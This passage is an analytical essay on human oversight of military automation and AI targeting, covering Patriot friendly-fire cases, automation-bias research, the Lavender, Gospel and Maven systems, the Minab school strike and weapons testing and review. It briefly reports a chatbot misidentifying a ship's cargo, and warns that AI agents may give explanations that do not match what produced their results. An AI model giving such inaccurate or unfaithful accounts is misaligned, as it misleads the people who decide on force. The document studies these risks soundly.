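Patriot crews were also at risk from friendly aircraft. AP reported that a day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

Commanders now wanted another check before any launch, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

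On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery reported it too. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which drew on a Central Command summary, each report reinforced the others. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the F/A-18s.

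Hawley's 2017 account differs on an important point. He writes that when the officer in charge at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", the officer meant only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The track was false, caused by electromagnetic interference with the radar. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor's seeker found White's aircraft when it switched on.

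Hawley's account of the mechanism is more convincing because the public summary did not explain what had fooled the operators. He also led the Army's follow-up study of crew performance and worked from the inquiry documents. But he wrote 14 years later, to support an argument about the dangers of automation. He adds that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, while Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both may be true if senior commanders rejected the board's advice.

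If Hawley is right, the safeguard introduced after the loss of the Tornado contributed to White's death. Standby gave people a chance to reconsider, but the order to end it was, in effect, an order to fire. A supervisor therefore has to know what each command will make the weapon do, as well as what the weapon has detected.

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire rate of 18%. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. As with the lorries and tanks, friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that a tiny chance of error per flight produced a large share of wrong strikes. The board judged the missile defence a substantial success overall, since none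 of the nine Iraqi missiles caused any damage. It also found that a largely automatic system was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft.

### What changed after 2003

After White's death, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that needed intercepting. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

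British commanders recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted reliable IFF, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for Patriot operators. The US Army added oversight of firing decisions and began to teach crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. It also tested a larger coordination centre, because it no longer thought two people in a van should make these decisions.

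These changes did not solve the problem. In 2007, Hawley reported that friendly-fire incidents were still far too common when soldiers tested new Patriot software the year before. In 2017, he wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The content of training had changed, but training was not much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient.

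The Army's air-defence chief, Major General Michael Vane, had asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley replied that people are very poor at watching a machine that usually works and taking over when it fails. In his view, an automatic system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. He had raised the same concerns in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

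### Experiments on trust in machines

Hawley attributes the Patriot errors partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may act on a wrong alert, or do nothing because no alert has sounded. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the Vincennes, whose Aegis system, they write, correctly identified the Iranian airliner, but whose crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement.

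In an earlier experiment, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify a military target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The researchers measured both faults by comparing the answers before and after the advice. How much people relied on the algorithm depended heavily on what they already knew about AI. The pattern resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence.

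In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers thought future officers might defer to machines because they expect to have to decide fast, or might be more careful because of their training. The cadets were less prone to bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the nine-country sample.

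The result is encouraging but is only weak evidence that military training caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to military training, and people who choose West Point may already differ from others. The public group came from nine countries and had answered earlier, when fewer people had used AI. The researchers say they cannot prove that training made the difference. The online survey, which took a median of 12 minutes, also did not reproduce the hours of boredom and sudden panic that supervising a weapon can involve.

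Other evidence is mixed on whether experience helps. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a study of mammogram reading in which less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation. In a 1998 study, experienced pilots were more likely than less experienced ones to miss a problem when the automation gave no warning. Both findings may hold, because experience could help someone spot bad advice while also teaching them to relax when a familiar machine gives no warning.

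Supervisors can also make more mistakes when a machine is very reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more such mistakes with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software may therefore reduce a weapon's errors but make its supervisor less likely to catch those that remain. If a weapon makes 20 errors and the supervisor catches half, 10 get through. If better software makes only 8 but a less watchful supervisor catches a quarter, 6 get through. That is fewer than before, but more than the 4 that would get through if the supervisor still caught half.

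People lose trust when they notice errors. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 68 people monitored simulated drones with an imperfect collision-avoidance aid. The aid tended to miss dangers for some participants and to give false alarms for others. When both kinds of error were equally noticeable, trust fell by similar amounts. In war, many errors are hard to notice, and a supervisor who never learns that a destroyed vehicle was civilian has no reason to trust the weapon less.

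*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends countering automation bias through training, design and organisational processes. The cadet study offers only indirect evidence about training. Neither it nor the drone experiment compared screen layouts or tested a compulsory delay, so the evidence for those remedies comes mostly from accidents such as the one involving the Tornado.

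### Why pressing a button is not enough

Campaigners had a similar worry about supervisors who add nothing. Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and set out its main elements in a 2016 paper. The paper's premises are that hardly anyone would accept a machine applying force with no human control, and that a person who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not really control the weapon.

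A supervisor who approves every prompt to strike adds no control over the weapon, and one who refuses some prompts may not either. Suppose 5 out of 100 prompts are wrong. A supervisor who blocks 5 at random, perhaps to look careful, will stop on average only one in 20 wrong strikes. To do better, the supervisor must be able to tell right prompts from wrong ones, which takes knowledge of the target, the weapon and the surroundings.

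Article 36 asks for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and for accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the place where it will be used. It also asks for timely human judgement, a potential for timely intervention, and accountability. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado operated the firing control themselves and had full authority under their rules. But they lacked information they needed, because nobody had taught them how easily a friendly aircraft could match the computer's criteria.

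Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, note that "meaningful human control" still has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised the phrase as subjective. Article 36 replies that it deliberately chose an open word so that states would have to work out what counts as enough. That is a fair way to start negotiations, but it does not help an officer who has to decide now whether a screen and a stop button give enough control.

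### The case for command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that the idea of control, which they understand as direct oversight with the power to intervene, is too limiting. They find it paradoxical to build autonomous machines and then restrict them with constant supervision. An enemy can jam the communications link that supervision needs, and waiting for a person to respond gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive.

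They propose treating the machine more like a subordinate. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. A machine would likewise receive its orders beforehand and act within them. Responsibility would stay with the commander and the unit. In 2023, Devitt modelled an earlier version of the idea on the directives that patients write in advance about their medical care.

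The disagreement with Article 36 is smaller than it looks, because Article 36 does not require constant supervision. It says only that a weapon operating for longer "may" need some way for a person to intervene, and it puts much of its emphasis on what the commander knows before launch. Both sides could accept a munition that searches a small, well-studied area for half an hour under strict orders.

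They differ more over prediction. Hepworth and colleagues want to shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences that resemble the commander's own, rather than predict what it will do, which they think may be impossible in some circumstances. But mission command works among people because a lieutenant fills gaps in the orders with common sense, and doesn't need to be told not to fire on a school bus. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines and that shared understanding applies only in part. A machine with less shared understanding needs more detailed orders, but a commander who cannot predict how it will interpret them does not know which details to add.

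Their main example is an uncrewed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, and the vehicle takes it even though its message to the commander doesn't get through. The commander learns of this partway through the detour and approves. That seems sensible, since the soldier might have died if the vehicle had waited.

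A weapon should be free to choose its route within its limits, but not to relax those limits because nobody answers its request to do so. For example, a munition with orders to stay within a 5 km stretch of road might lose its link and then detect what looks like a column of tanks 300 metres beyond the boundary. If it attacks and the column turns out to be lorries full of refugees, the commander can't undo the harm by disapproving afterwards.

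### When the link fails

In a 30-minute search, the drone looking for tanks among civilian lorries makes 0.25 false matches on average. A supervisor who catches 80% of these errors would reduce the average number of lorries hit to 0.05. If jamming cuts the link after 15 minutes and the drone goes on attacking, the figure rises to 0.15, because nobody checks the matches made in the second half. If the drone stops attacking when the link fails, the figure is 0.025, but half of the search is lost.

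Stopping when the link is lost also gives the enemy an easy defence, since a jammer could disarm every drone in range. Supporters of command are right that this is a serious military disadvantage. But if the commander approved the attack on the assumption that a supervisor would catch four errors out of five, an attack without the supervisor is no longer the one they approved. The weapon can carry on under its original orders if the attack would have been acceptable without a supervisor, for example against warships in an area with no civilian shipping. Otherwise, it should hold fire until the link returns or its time runs out.

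The weapon also has to detect that the link has failed. If it strikes unless someone says no, it can't tell whether the supervisor has no objection or is being jammed, because it receives no signal in either case. Designers can have the control station send a regular signal and make the weapon hold fire when the signal stops. Requiring approval for each strike also makes the weapon hold fire when the link fails, but delays each strike by seconds. Designers of a ship's missile defence seldom face this choice, because the supervisor is aboard the same ship and can switch it off without a radio link.

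## AI that recommends targets to people

When a decision-support system recommends a target, a person approves or rejects it, usually before anyone launches a weapon. Whoever approves the strike knows what the weapon is going to hit, which seems to remove the problem of the officer in the valley, but the software may already have done much of the choosing.

### From raw data to an approved strike

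Suppose an army wants to destroy enemy ammunition stores in a city of 40,000 buildings. Its software collects satellite images, phone locations, intercepted calls and old intelligence files, and matches them to buildings. It then scores each building by how closely it resembles known ammunition stores and sends a list of the 50 highest-scoring buildings to a reviewer.

| Step | What the software has settled | What the reviewer can see |
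|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Which records belong to which building | Usually a summary, and seldom any sign of missing sources |
| Scoring patterns | How much each pattern adds to the score | A number or rank, perhaps with the main reasons |
| Nominating targets | Which 39,950 buildings drop out | The 50 that remain |
| Human review | The order of the list and what appears first in each file | The file, and the original images if there is time to open them |
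| Strike | Often the suggested weapon and route | The target, the time and the weapon |

Engineers choose the data beforehand, and a commander may choose the cut-off. The reviewer often has no part in either choice.

The reviewer knows the building and the hour of the strike, unlike the officer in the valley, who knew only the target profile and not the vehicle. But the reviewer may not know why the building is on the list or which alternatives the software dropped. The software might list a store beside a clinic and drop an equally useful store on an empty industrial estate, which the reviewer would probably have preferred. An unexplained score of 0.93 is also hard to check because it gives the reviewer no evidence to question. A reviewer who reads that lorries visit a building every night can ask whether they are delivering ammunition or flour.

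Older software was easier to check than systems that learn from data. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) describe traditional systems that follow fixed rules, such as a formula for an aircraft's range based on its fuel and speed. A navigator can check the result by hand. Some learned systems instead use a person's contacts to estimate whether they have links to a terrorist organisation, or how senior they are in it. Nobody can redo that estimate by hand, and the truth may never be known. Nadibaidze and colleagues also caution against the word "support", because the software sometimes appears to weaken human judgement.

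### Gospel and Lavender

Two Israeli systems used in the Gaza war made this kind of software widely known. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender recommends people. In November 2023, the Israeli army described Gospel on its website as a tool for producing targets quickly, and said the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification.

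Much of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli magazine +972. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him anonymously that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 of them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers put the error rate at about 10%, based on a manual check of several hundred names.

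At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. Checking for a male voice would catch a phone that a militant had passed to his wife, but not a man who shared a militant's name or a police officer whose pattern of calls resembled a militant's. Abraham's sources described both kinds of mistake that the check would miss.

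The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The two sides disagree about both what the software did and how carefully people checked it. Records of what analysts saw on their screens could settle much of this, but outsiders do not have them. Nadibaidze and colleagues, who review both systems, warn that it is difficult to identify the precise role of such software in a particular use of force without privileged access.

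### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on what Maven does. The system combines radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposes a direction of attack and a munition. A commander can identify a target and order the strike in the same system. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

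Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds. He also said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Less is public about Israel's systems in this war. In Shalev and Diamond's *Hacked traffic cameras and US intelligence*, an Israeli source described an AI-powered "target production machine" whose data sources included hacked cameras in Tehran. This description suggests how Israel gathered its evidence but not how people reviewed the results.

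Accounts also differ on what Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, did inside Maven. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes it as ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting a legal justification for each strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, mentions only that it scanned and summarised documents. Both accounts may be right, but the functions they describe affect a reviewer differently. A summary can leave out an important fact about one target, while a ranking affects which targets get attention at all. A ready-made legal justification could also make a doubtful target look as if someone had already examined it. According to Klare, the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and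 recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

Officials said Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times. This figure measures preparation time, not how long a person spent reviewing each target, so it is not comparable with the 20 seconds reported for Lavender. Albergotti's sources say people would have looked over planned targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein said reviewers had exceedingly little time, but he gave no figure.

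The error rates cited for Maven are old. Air Force Times reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These Pentagon figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, and Maven did not include Claude until late that year. They also measure object recognition, but the best-known mistake of the war involved a building whose use had changed.

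### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and other counts reach 175. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though it has said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. O'Connor wrote in late November that the Pentagon had not released its findings, so the fullest account comes from anonymous officials who worked on the inquiry and spoke to Bloomberg.

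The school stood on land that was once part of the military compound. By 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and logged them in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The old classification was entered into Maven with the other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

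People then reviewed it. Such reviews usually involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Several reviewers who rely on the same wrong entry give little more protection than one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made a similar mistake when they treated each further failure to reply as new evidence.

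Other safeguards also failed. Three sources told CNN that, for "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The targeting platform displayed these warnings. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one. ProPublica found that the Pentagon had refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign, but officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the team reviewed the school.

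Officials have given different accounts of AI's role in the strike. In March they told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the target lists. In September, officials involved in the inquiry listed over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. They said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it was unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

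These accounts are compatible. The wrong entry was years older than Maven's recommendation, and the software may have worked as its makers intended while some staff trusted it to do a check it did not do. The accounts do not show that AI caused the strike. People compiling a list by hand could easily have included a site listed as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility. AI may have helped the military prepare more than 1,000 targets in a few days, which left less time for each. But The Decoder reports that people had reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting the database, so more time would not necessarily have saved the school.

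### Language models and software agents

A language model can also introduce an error that was not in any database. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that, during the same war, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had given a chatbot details of the ship's manifest along with classified and public information, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* adds that the analyst then used AI again to put the claim into the standard format of an intelligence report, which decision-makers are used to trusting.

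Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the evidence more closely and called off the operation. The human check worked because somebody went back to the source of the claim instead of rereading the report. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* notes that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single set of guidelines for using such tools, so another analyst might not have to disclose that a claim came from a chatbot.

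Software agents go further by combining a language model with tools, such as databases or control of a drone's camera, and taking a series of steps towards a goal. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) identifies four features that make agents attractive to armed forces: initiative, interpretation, the ability to set sub-goals, and a memory that changes with experience. In one of the paper's examples, a commander tells an agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one.

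The agent could send another drone to look on its own initiative. It might interpret a patch of blue in three camera feeds as the hostage's clothing. It could divide the search into smaller tasks and reorder them when a road closes. If its memory included an earlier mission in which tree shade altered a vehicle's colour, it might accept a less certain match this time. The commander then sees a recommendation of "truck 3" with some reasons. With a different memory or interpretation of the order, the agent might have recommended "truck 5" for reasons that looked just as good.

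Davidovic acknowledges it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. The paper bases its account of them mainly on Lattice, a command system made by the American company Anduril, and there is no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Davidovic's central argument is that human judgement must, at a minimum, be part of the explanation of why force hit one target and not another. If an agent selects and interprets the evidence, the explanation is mostly what the agent did, even if a person signs the order. Davidovic compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was nearby and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor decides to charge the suspect, but the missing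 video explains the mistake.

Davidovic argues that the judgement people exercise when they build and test the agent is too remote from a particular strike, because an agent changes its plans as circumstances change. Nor could a person supervise the agent as it works, because no one could follow so many steps in real time. The supervisor would need more AI, which would also have to interpret its inputs. Davidovic concludes that a final human sign-off would provide little more than the appearance of control, but considers a ban unrealistic. Davidovic instead recommends better testing, safeguards that do not depend on a language model's interpretation, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome.

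The police example is a good argument against relying on a signature, but it does not show that every final review is meaningless. Prosecutors always depend on evidence that others have selected, and commanders have long depended on staff officers. They can still review a conclusion properly if they see the evidence against it and can question whoever left something out. An agent can also write an explanation, but it may not match what actually produced the result. A commander considering six trucks could still open all the camera feeds and compare them. With a thousand targets to approve in a few days, hardly anyone could do that for each one, which makes Davidovic's conclusion much harder to reject.

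### The people who fit the software into a command

Some of these problems are the job of people called integrators. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) places them between the developers who create an AI system and the users who act on its output. Integrators include project managers, lawyers, systems engineers and specialists in how people use machines. They tell developers how a military command works in practice, and make sure users understand what is on the screen and how to question it.

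The article is about decisions to go to war, but its examples also apply to single strikes. In the Second World War, Japanese forces reused codewords, which helped American codebreakers uncover the plan to attack Midway. In 2025 senior American officials discussed an imminent attack on Yemen in a chat on the app Signal, to which one of them had accidentally added a journalist. The app's encryption worked, but nobody had checked that the phone numbers belonged to the right people.

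At Minab, some staff expected Maven to catch stale intelligence, while Palantir says it had no such responsibility. People familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that users of tools like Maven often make assumptions that differ from the contract terms. Palantir had former officials at Central Command's headquarters, but their job was to keep the software running inside secure military networks. A good integrator would have asked staff what they thought the software checked and told them how that differed from what it did check. They might also have connected the 2019 note to the target database, or made the software block a target until someone had dealt with a warning about old intelligence.

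An integrator cannot do much if commanders overrule such a block to save time. Müller and colleagues also point out that users often cannot say exactly what they want from AI beyond good advice, and that nobody can know what would have happened if a country had decided against war. Individual strikes are easier to learn from because an investigator can often find out whether a building was a school.

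### How the tools could protect civilians

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab. The school had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings, and software can compare thousands of sites with public records and new satellite images far faster than people can. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for signs of civilian use. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. But Maven still cannot correct the official database itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

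Suppose a list of 1,000 proposed targets includes 20 buildings that civilians now use, and reviewers have 40 hours in all. If they divide the time equally, each target gets 2.4 minutes. A tool that flags 80% of the civilian buildings, and mistakenly flags 5% of the other targets, would produce 16 correct flags and 49 false ones. The reviewers could then spend about 37 minutes on each of the 65 flagged targets and would probably save most of the 16 civilian buildings. The other four civilian buildings would get no review unless the reviewers reserved some time for unflagged targets.

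An army could use records to find out whether real tools help this much. For each target, it would need to record the sources and their dates, the software version, the score, and any warnings with the name of whoever dismissed them. It would also need to record which original evidence the reviewer opened, for how long, and why they approved or rejected the target. A sample of the candidates just below the cut-off would show what the software left out. The army could also slip known schools and clinics into practice lists and count how many the reviewers caught, with and without the tool.

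Armed forces need to investigate strikes afterwards as well as keep records beforehand. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, not whether a person or a machine made the decision. An army that never investigates what it hit cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Lewis added that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them.

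Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes temporarily suspending a system from comparable missions when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. That would give an army time to find the fault before it causes the same harm elsewhere. But investigators would need good records to know which system was involved. An army also should not lose a tool that flags civilians because a different part of the platform failed.

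### Which planning tools count

Armed forces use decision-support software for everything from maintenance to air strikes, so it would make little sense to demand such records for all of it. Davidovic's question of why one target was hit and not another is a good start, but it overlooks software that leaves the target alone and changes the size of the bomb. A more complete test has two parts:

- Does anyone use the output to plan or approve a particular attack?
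- If the output were wrong, could that change what the attack hits, when it happens, which weapon it uses, or how much civilian harm planners expect?

If the answer to both questions is yes, the tool in that use is related to applying force, even if a person makes the final decision.

| Tool and use | Related to applying force? |
|---|---|
| Forecasting brake pads for a fleet of lorries | No, because nobody plans an attack with it |
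| Estimating traffic to choose a supply route | No |
| Estimating traffic to decide when to bomb a bridge | Yes, because it affects the timing and the expected civilian harm |
| Translating an intercepted call for a target file | Yes, because a wrong word could identify the wrong house |
| Checking a target list for schools | Yes, because reviewers may treat the absence of a flag as clearance |

The test applies to each use of a tool, so one part of a platform such as Maven may count while another does not. The test does not measure risk, so a translation that goes straight into a target file and one that two linguists check independently both count, although the second carries less risk.

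Information can also move from one use to another. An analyst may ask a chatbot to summarise shipping records for a routine briefing. A month later, a planner may copy a sentence from that summary into a proposal to attack a ship. The sentence is then part of the case for the attack, but the planner may not know that a chatbot wrote it. Analysts would therefore have to label chatbot-written text and link it to its sources from the start, even in work unrelated to an attack.

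## Testing and legal review before use

Commanders depend on engineers' tests to know what might set off a munition. Lawyers use the test results to decide whether the armed forces may use the weapon and on what conditions. Engineers and lawyers usually finish this work long before anyone knows where the munition will search for targets.

### From a stated task to a tested weapon

Testers need a precise description of the weapon's task. "Find tanks" is too vague because it doesn't specify where to look or what counts as an error. They can test "strike four named types of tank on open roads, by day and in dry weather, and leave every other vehicle alone". Because this description rules out other vehicles, testers know to put lorries, buses and combine harvesters on the road as well as tanks.

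Testers usually begin with simulation, which is cheap and lets them try situations too dangerous to stage. But simulated lorries may look cleaner to an infrared sensor than real ones, so testers have to run some of the same scenes on a real range and compare the results before they rely on the simulator for the rest. The Department of Defense has set procedures for validating simulations that are critical to its operational tests.

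In field trials, testers can fly a munition's sensor and software without a warhead and record what it would have struck. The Defense Science Board (2024) distinguishes developmental testing, which checks that a system meets its design requirements, from operational testing, which checks how it performs in realistic use. A munition that works well when its engineers operate it might perform badly when tired soldiers enter the wrong search area.

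Another team then plays the enemy. It hides tanks under netting, builds heated decoys and jams the radio link. It should also try to make protected objects look like targets. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. The army would learn little from an error rate here, so the team should record how long it needed to fool the weapon and what materials it used.

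Test results should determine the weapon's operating limits. If false matches become more common at dusk, the army can restrict the weapon to daylight. Users' training should then include cases in which the weapon is wrong, which the Patriot crews of 2003 rarely practised. When the software, the sensor or the intended surroundings change, testers have to repeat at least some of the tests.

### How much a faultless record proves

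Suppose the munition passes n civilian lorries in trials and strikes none of them. Let p be its false-match rate, the chance that it strikes a civilian lorry in one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the chance that it strikes none is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which the chance of a faultless record, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a faultless record would occur less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

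After 300 faultless trials the bound is therefore about 1%. A munition with a true error rate of exactly 1% would get through 300 trials without an error 4.9% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. So 300 faultless trials do not rule that rate out. On the busy road in the earlier example, a 1% rate meant that half of everything the drone hit was a lorry. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 faultless trials, or about 4,700 trials if the munition makes a single error.

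The true rate may be far lower than the bound. The bound also depends on what testers count as a trial. Flying past 30 lorries ten times each gives 300 encounters, but if the software treats a given lorry the same way every time, these amount to only 30 trials and the bound is nearly 10%.

Repeated attempts can also make a result look better than it is. Suppose developers make 20 versions of a munition, each with a true false-match rate of 1%, and test each version on 300 new lorries. There is about a 63% chance that at least one version makes no errors, just by luck. If the army hears only about that version, it will overestimate the munition's accuracy. Testers can prevent this by fixing the number of trials and the pass mark beforehand and reporting every attempt.

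Even a valid bound on the error rate applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If 290 of the 300 lorries were on open roads and 10 were in villages, the bound for villages alone is about 26%. To get a bound of 1% for every combination of five landscapes, day or night, and three kinds of weather, testers would need 300 trials for each of the 30 combinations, or 9,000 in all. A bound of 0.1% would take 90,000 trials, or 7,500 hours at five minutes each. Trials in a desert, however many, put no bound on errors in a farming district, because a system can fail in new surroundings, as the radar networks did.

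The 3/n rule is too pessimistic for a pressure mine because it is based only on the number of trials. A few dozen trials can establish the weight that compresses the mine's spring, and physics then predicts what heavier and lighter objects will do. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a neural network will respond to an unfamiliar vehicle, so the number of trials matters much more. Simulation can increase that number enormously, but a million faultless simulated encounters put an upper limit on the error rate only for the conditions simulated.

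### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires legal review of new weapons. A party to the treaty that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

The legal review covers the weapon's normal or expected use. A state need not foresee every misuse, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) sets out the usual steps. Reviewers first look for a treaty or customary rule that specifically bans or restricts the weapon. If they find none, they apply general rules, such as the bans on indiscriminate weapons and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. For an autonomous weapon, they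 should also ask whether its use can comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. If no rule covers the case, they turn to the Martens clause, which refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Lawyers disagree about whether that clause alone can make a weapon unlawful.

Whether the munition over the valley road is lawful would probably depend on where it is used. Reviewers might find it lawful in open country where hardly any civilians drive, but unlawful in a town. Boulanin notes that a state can write such findings into the weapon's operating procedures or into its rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use force. Commanders then have limits to follow as well as permission to use the weapon.

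Each state decides who carries out the review. Buchan writes that the reviewer can be a standing committee, a single defence official or even a commander on the battlefield, as long as they have enough legal expertise. Reviewers must also be able to follow the test results and the account of how developers trained the system, though they need not be engineers. A commander in the field will often be unable to do this for an AI weapon, or to reach anyone who can.

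Buchan also says that when technical experts cannot soundly explain a system, its good test results may be "more luck than judgement". That seems too harsh on a very large trial, since 3,000 faultless encounters are unlikely to be luck. But the worry is reasonable if the weapon will be used somewhere unlike the test site, because only an explanation could show whether the results still apply there. If the experts cannot satisfy the reviewers, Buchan suggests conditions such as defensive use only, stable and predictable surroundings, or direct human control throughout. If those conditions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewers may have to reject the weapon.

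Compliance with the duty is poor. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. States usually keep the reviews secret, and no international body checks them.

### States outside the Protocol

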